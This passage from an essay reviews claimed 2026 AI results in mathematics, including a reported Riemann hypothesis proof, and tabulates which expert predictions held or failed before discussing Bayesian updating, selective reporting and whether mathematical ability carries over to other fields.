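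In the January interview he named some signs that would change his mind, including an interesting new definition, a new technique, and a theory. These are good tests because he named them before the results came. A later review graded at least one device in the October proofs as new, so models have arguably met the standard for a technique, but the case that they have produced a theory is weaker.

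Tao's opinion has also changed. In September 2024 he compared an OpenAI model to "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student". By March 2026 he considered current models "ready for primetime", according to *AI Is Ready for Primetime in Math and Theoretical Physics* (Nicholson, 2026). He made his remark about Everest a month later. The two views are compatible, since a tool can be ready for daily use and still be far from solving the greatest problems. That spring he also told an interviewer that teams of humans and AI would dominate mathematics "for a lot longer", as Hvylya reports. The Riemann proof, which came from such a team, fits that forecast better than it fits the one about 2050.

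### OpenAI's ten results of August 2026

On August 1, 2026, OpenAI published results on ten problems, obtained with an internal version of its Astra model. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes them as problems with no progress on the main result for at least a decade. One was Ehrhart's volume conjecture, which concerns the largest convex shape whose centre of mass is the only whole-number grid point inside it. In the plane, the largest area is 4½, achieved by the triangle with corners at (−1, −1), (2, −1) and (−1, 2). The model settled the question in every dimension. Another result was the first group shown not to be *sofic*, meaning that no finite sets of permutations imitate it well. Group theorists had looked for one for years. All ten results came with Lean proofs.

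Litt called the results "a big deal". Bloom called them "big news", according to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Scientific Capabilities* (2026), but he rejected talk of replacing mathematicians because the system had drawn on more than a century of theory. His caution is compatible with his praise and with everything that happened afterwards. It isn't a prediction that models will stop making progress once they have used up that theory, though some readers may have taken it as one.

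Alpöge then tried the same problems with Claude Fable 5. It solved five within a day, with a generic prompt, no internet access and no help. Gary Marcus said that OpenAI "didn't even have a control group" and that most people had fallen for its publicity. This was a fair criticism of OpenAI's claim to have a much better model, and thezvi agreed that the company should have run an older model on the problems with a similar budget. But, as with the unit distance result, an older model's success means that AI was already stronger than people had thought, which does not support scepticism about AI.

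One of the ten problems, about games played with quantum particles, had a small control. Henry Yuen, who had spent years on the problem, had set GPT-5.5 to work on it a month earlier, and the model made little progress. Fable solved that problem too. The two models found essentially the same argument only for Ehrhart's conjecture, so Fable was probably not repeating leaked solutions to the others.

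A record should keep exact words, because even a price can be misread. Willison (2026) thought OpenAI had spent less than $2,000 on each problem, but the company had given that figure as the total for all ten.

### Forecasts for the Riemann hypothesis

Nine days later, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that an employee had asked Claude to make a serious attempt at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it proved that at least 67.2% of the zeta function's relevant zeros lie where all of them must lie if the hypothesis is true. The previous record was 41.6%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* stated that the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved" than a week earlier, and quoted James Maynard, who saw "no pathway" from those approaches to a full proof.

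A proof came about three months later. Maynard's remark remains accurate because it was only about those approaches, and Alpöge's timeline of the proof begins with a different result, which OpenAI announced in October. The magazine's sentence also described only that week. A reader who took it to mean that AI was no closer to being able to prove the hypothesis would have been badly misled, since the same article reported that the model, after 650 failed ideas, made a contribution that impressed specialists.

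The actual forecasts did worse. A week before the proof, forecasters on the site Metaculus expected one around 2035, and in July they had expected one in the 2040s. Zvi thinks they really expected it somewhat earlier, because many forecasters forget to update their numbers. Other questions on such sites are hard to compare because of their rules. In a June 2026 copy of Metaculus (2024), 17 forecasters gave December 2035 for AI solving any Millennium problem, but the AI had to work independently and a journal had to publish the proof. In February 2026, traders in a small Manifold market, *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*, put the chance of no proof at 75%, and that market also required publication. Those traders may still be right under the rules, because journals are slow.

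Claude put the chance of a proof within a particular 40 days at 0.05%, and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". Metaculus forecasters gave a 50% chance of a proof by 2035. If the chance is the same every day, that implies a chance of nearly 1% in any given 40 days, which is well over ten times Claude's estimate and above the level Claude called badly miscalibrated.

Some forecasts did well. A piece Myk posted on July 20 predicted that the hypothesis would fall on November 21, 2026, the day of the Lean certification. But the same piece had Gödel's theorems falling the following February, so it is better read as a joke that got one date right by luck. Successful forecasts should be checked for cherry-picking just as failed ones should. *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) is a better example. In November 2025, its 230 forecasters put the chance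 at 38%, a respectable number for something that most people considered science fiction.

The table gathers the main entries for mathematics.

| Date | Statement | Limit it implies | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | *Proof or Bluff?*: the best model scores under 25% on the USAMO | Models of the time can't reliably write olympiad proofs | True when made; passed in July 2025 |
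| March 2025 | Litt: 25% chance of *Annals*-level papers by AI by 2030 | Probably not before 2030 | Litt has expected to lose since February 2026 |
| July 2025 | Litt: a Riemann proof by AI not "clearly on the horizon" | None after July 2025 | A caution, true when made |
| August 2025 | Riehl: "we aren't quite there, yet" on verified proofs of research problems | No such proofs in 2025 | Passed by January 2026 for a modest problem, by August for major ones |
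| October 2025 | Bloom: GPT-5 found existing Erdős solutions and did not discover them | None on later models | Held |
| Late 2025 | Tao, to Live Science: AI will soon sweep through thousands of conjectures | None; a forecast of success | Held, sooner than he suggested |
| December 2025 | Bloom: the proof of Erdős problem 124 was easy | None on later models | Held |
| January 2026 | Litt: AI will solve no Millennium problem autonomously in ten years | None before 2036 | Failed in September 2026, unless the agents had outside ideas |
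| April 2026 | Tao: AIs "nowhere near the Mount Everests of math" | Great problems out of reach at the time | Passed within five months |
| April 2026 | Pak: AI won't dent questions such as π + e | No progress by AI on that kind of question | The Millennium results don't bear on it |
| August 2026 | Maynard: "no pathway" from Claude's approaches to a Riemann proof | Those approaches won't prove it | Held; the proof began elsewhere |
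| August 2026 | Schneier on Security: no AI has yet built a substantial new theory | None on later models | Not clearly passed; few people yet understand the Riemann proof |
| October 2026 | Tao: a Riemann proof perhaps by 2050 | Probably decades away | Failed in 35 days |
| November 2026 | Metaculus: a Riemann proof around 2035 | Probably not for years | Failed in a week |

The entries that held up are mostly about a particular result or what models had done by a certain date. Those that failed mostly claimed that the models of the time were far from some famous goal. This pattern may partly reflect how the entries were chosen, but it makes sense, because Bloom and Maynard could examine a proof and say what was in it, while nobody had a good way to measure how far away the next proof was.

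### Updating on several results

How much a result should shift your opinion depends on how much better one explanation predicts it than another. Suppose you are choosing between two hypotheses about AI in mathematics. Under the first, AI solves only unusually easy problems, including some famous ones with a short solution that everyone missed. Under the second, AI has broad ability and can solve a good share of hard problems. You begin by giving the second a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. Before each result, you write down how likely it is under each hypothesis. The numbers in the next table are invented.

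| Result in 2026 | Chance if only easy problems fall | Chance if ability is broad | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance, May | 40% | 60% | 1.5 |
| Ten problems, August | 20% | 60% | 3 |
| Mass release, October | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Riemann hypothesis, November | 2% | 20% | 10 |

The factor is the second chance divided by the first. Multiplying the four factors gives 225, which raises the odds that ability is broad from 1 to 4 (a 20% chance) to about 56 to 1 (98%). Even the Riemann proof on its own would have raised the chance only to 71%.

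But 98% is too high, because the results are related. You can multiply the factors only if each chance takes the earlier results into account. By October, you knew from the August results that one model had solved several well-known problems. Someone who believed that AI solves only easy problems would have concluded that there were more easy ones than expected, and would have been less surprised by the next batch. Results within a batch are related too. Giving each of the ten August results its own factor of 1.5 would multiply the odds by 58, which is too much because all ten came from the same model and the same company chose what to publish.

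Selective reporting weakens the total further. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of solving any given well-known problem if it can solve only easy ones, and a 20% chance if its ability is broad. If a company names one problem in advance and the model solves it, the factor is 10. If the company tries 100 problems without disclosing this and announces that the model has solved one or more, the chance of an announcement is 87% if the model can solve only easy problems and practically 100% if its ability is broad. The factor is then 1.15, so the announcement is almost no evidence of broad ability. Knowing how many of the 100 problems the model solved would restore most of the information. A modest result reported with the number of attempts can therefore be stronger evidence than a spectacular one reported without it. Tao and three colleagues gave a full count when they tried Google's AlphaEvolve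 system on 67 problems in 2025. They reported that it improved slightly on the best known answer for 23 and equalled it for 36, which leaves eight where it did worse.

Suppose that after allowing for both problems you reduce the four factors to 1.2, 1.3, 2 and 4. Their product is about 12.5, and the final chance is 76% instead of 98%. The Riemann hypothesis keeps the largest factor because people had named it long before. It still isn't quite a case of one problem chosen in advance, since several companies were trying several famous problems. djbinder's ranking of open problems avoids much of the selection because it also includes problems that AI hasn't solved.

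Failures belong in the series as well. If Claude had a 99% chance of failing to prove the hypothesis in August under the first hypothesis and a 90% chance under the second, its failure should have multiplied the odds of the second over the first by 0.91. This lowers the odds much less than a success would have raised them, because failure was likely under both hypotheses.

People can also overreact. Zvi quotes Patrick McKenzie, a writer on finance and software, who reported that the betting-market probability of somebody settling P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50% within about a week of the Riemann proof. To justify that rise in the odds, the week's news would have to be at least 19 times as likely if the problem will be settled by then as if it won't. Zvi called the jump an overreaction, though he thought 5% had been too low and had no strong opinion on the new price.

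In the January interview, Litt said that when a model produces a proof, it is easy to look at it and decide that the problem wasn't hard after all. This bookkeeping guards against that temptation. Anyone who fills in the "only easy problems" column after seeing the proof can make every result look likely.

### Whether success carries over from mathematics

A third hypothesis is that AI's ability is broad only where a computer can check the answer. It predicts every result in the table as well as the second hypothesis does, so the factor between them is 1 for each result. Because no number of theorems would change their relative odds, distinguishing them requires evidence from other fields.

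Alberto gives the usual argument that AI's mathematical ability may not carry over to other tasks. Developers train models by rewarding correct answers, and correct answers are easier to identify in mathematics than in any other major field. He thinks this makes mathematics easy for AI, though not easy in general. He contrasts it with skills that people can't fully put into words, even ones as simple as turning a screw. Understanding AI describes a hypothetical world in which models solve the toughest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding.

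A checker helps after training too. Suppose a model solves a problem in one attempt out of 100. If it makes 300 attempts, there is a 95% chance that at least one is right, and Lean will identify it. Without a checker, somebody has to choose among 300 plausible answers, of which about three are correct, so the same model would look much less capable.

Some fields do have a check, but it is slow. In the introduction to *Terence Tao*, his interview with Tao, Patel points out that Copernicus's model of the planets, with its circular orbits, made less accurate predictions than the Earth-centred model it eventually replaced. A system rewarded for accurate predictions would have rejected Copernicus's model. Astronomers needed decades to find out that it was the better idea.

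Litt, however, said in January that there was nothing special about mathematics. He thought the main obstacle there, as in other work, was that models couldn't keep going on a task that takes a person six months. If that is right, whatever helped them write hundred-page proofs should help in other fields. Martin Bridson, the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, also expects progress to extend beyond mathematics. According to Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*, he compared mathematics to the canary in a coal mine and said that scientific advances people had thought decades away might come much sooner.

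Physics offers some support. According to Nicholson, Tao meant theoretical physics as well as mathematics when he called current models "ready for primetime" in March. But this is one expert's judgement, not a test, and much of theoretical physics is mathematics. It also leaves open whether a model can interpret a puzzling experiment, a part of physics where checks are slow or missing.

Models have also had some success at code-breaking (cryptanalysis). Schneier on Security mentions two results that Anthropic published in July 2026, and Willison reports that the company spent $100,000 running Claude to find cryptographic weaknesses. But cryptanalysis is largely mathematics too, and researchers can usually check whether an attack works, so the third hypothesis also predicts this success.

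Software is a mixed case, because a computer can test whether code runs but not whether anyone needs it. thezvi points out that much of AI research can be checked, since people who try to speed something up know whether they succeeded. Rapid progress in AI research would also fit the third hypothesis. Inferring from it that AI can do the rest of a programmer's job, such as deciding what to build, would repeat Hinton's mistake about radiologists.

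Only readers can judge whether fiction is good. Chakrabarty and colleagues studied 14,419 self-published ebooks and found that the share of observed sales going to books with more than 25% detected AI text rose from almost zero to roughly 20% by the second quarter of 2026. One such book earned $643,000, according to MINT Research (2026). These sales disprove the claim that people would never pay for such books. But sales don't measure quality very well, people may have written much of the books' text, and the result has no bearing on whether a model can write a great novel.

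None of this evidence counts strongly against the third hypothesis. The best evidence against it would come from work that nobody can assess quickly, so new entries in the record would be most useful there. To test Bridson's forecast, somebody could ask specialists in several sciences now which results they consider decades away, publish the list, and review it each year. For software, a critic could predict what share of AI-written programs will still have users after two years. A novelist who thinks models lack something could name the readers whose judgement would count and let them choose between unlabelled books.
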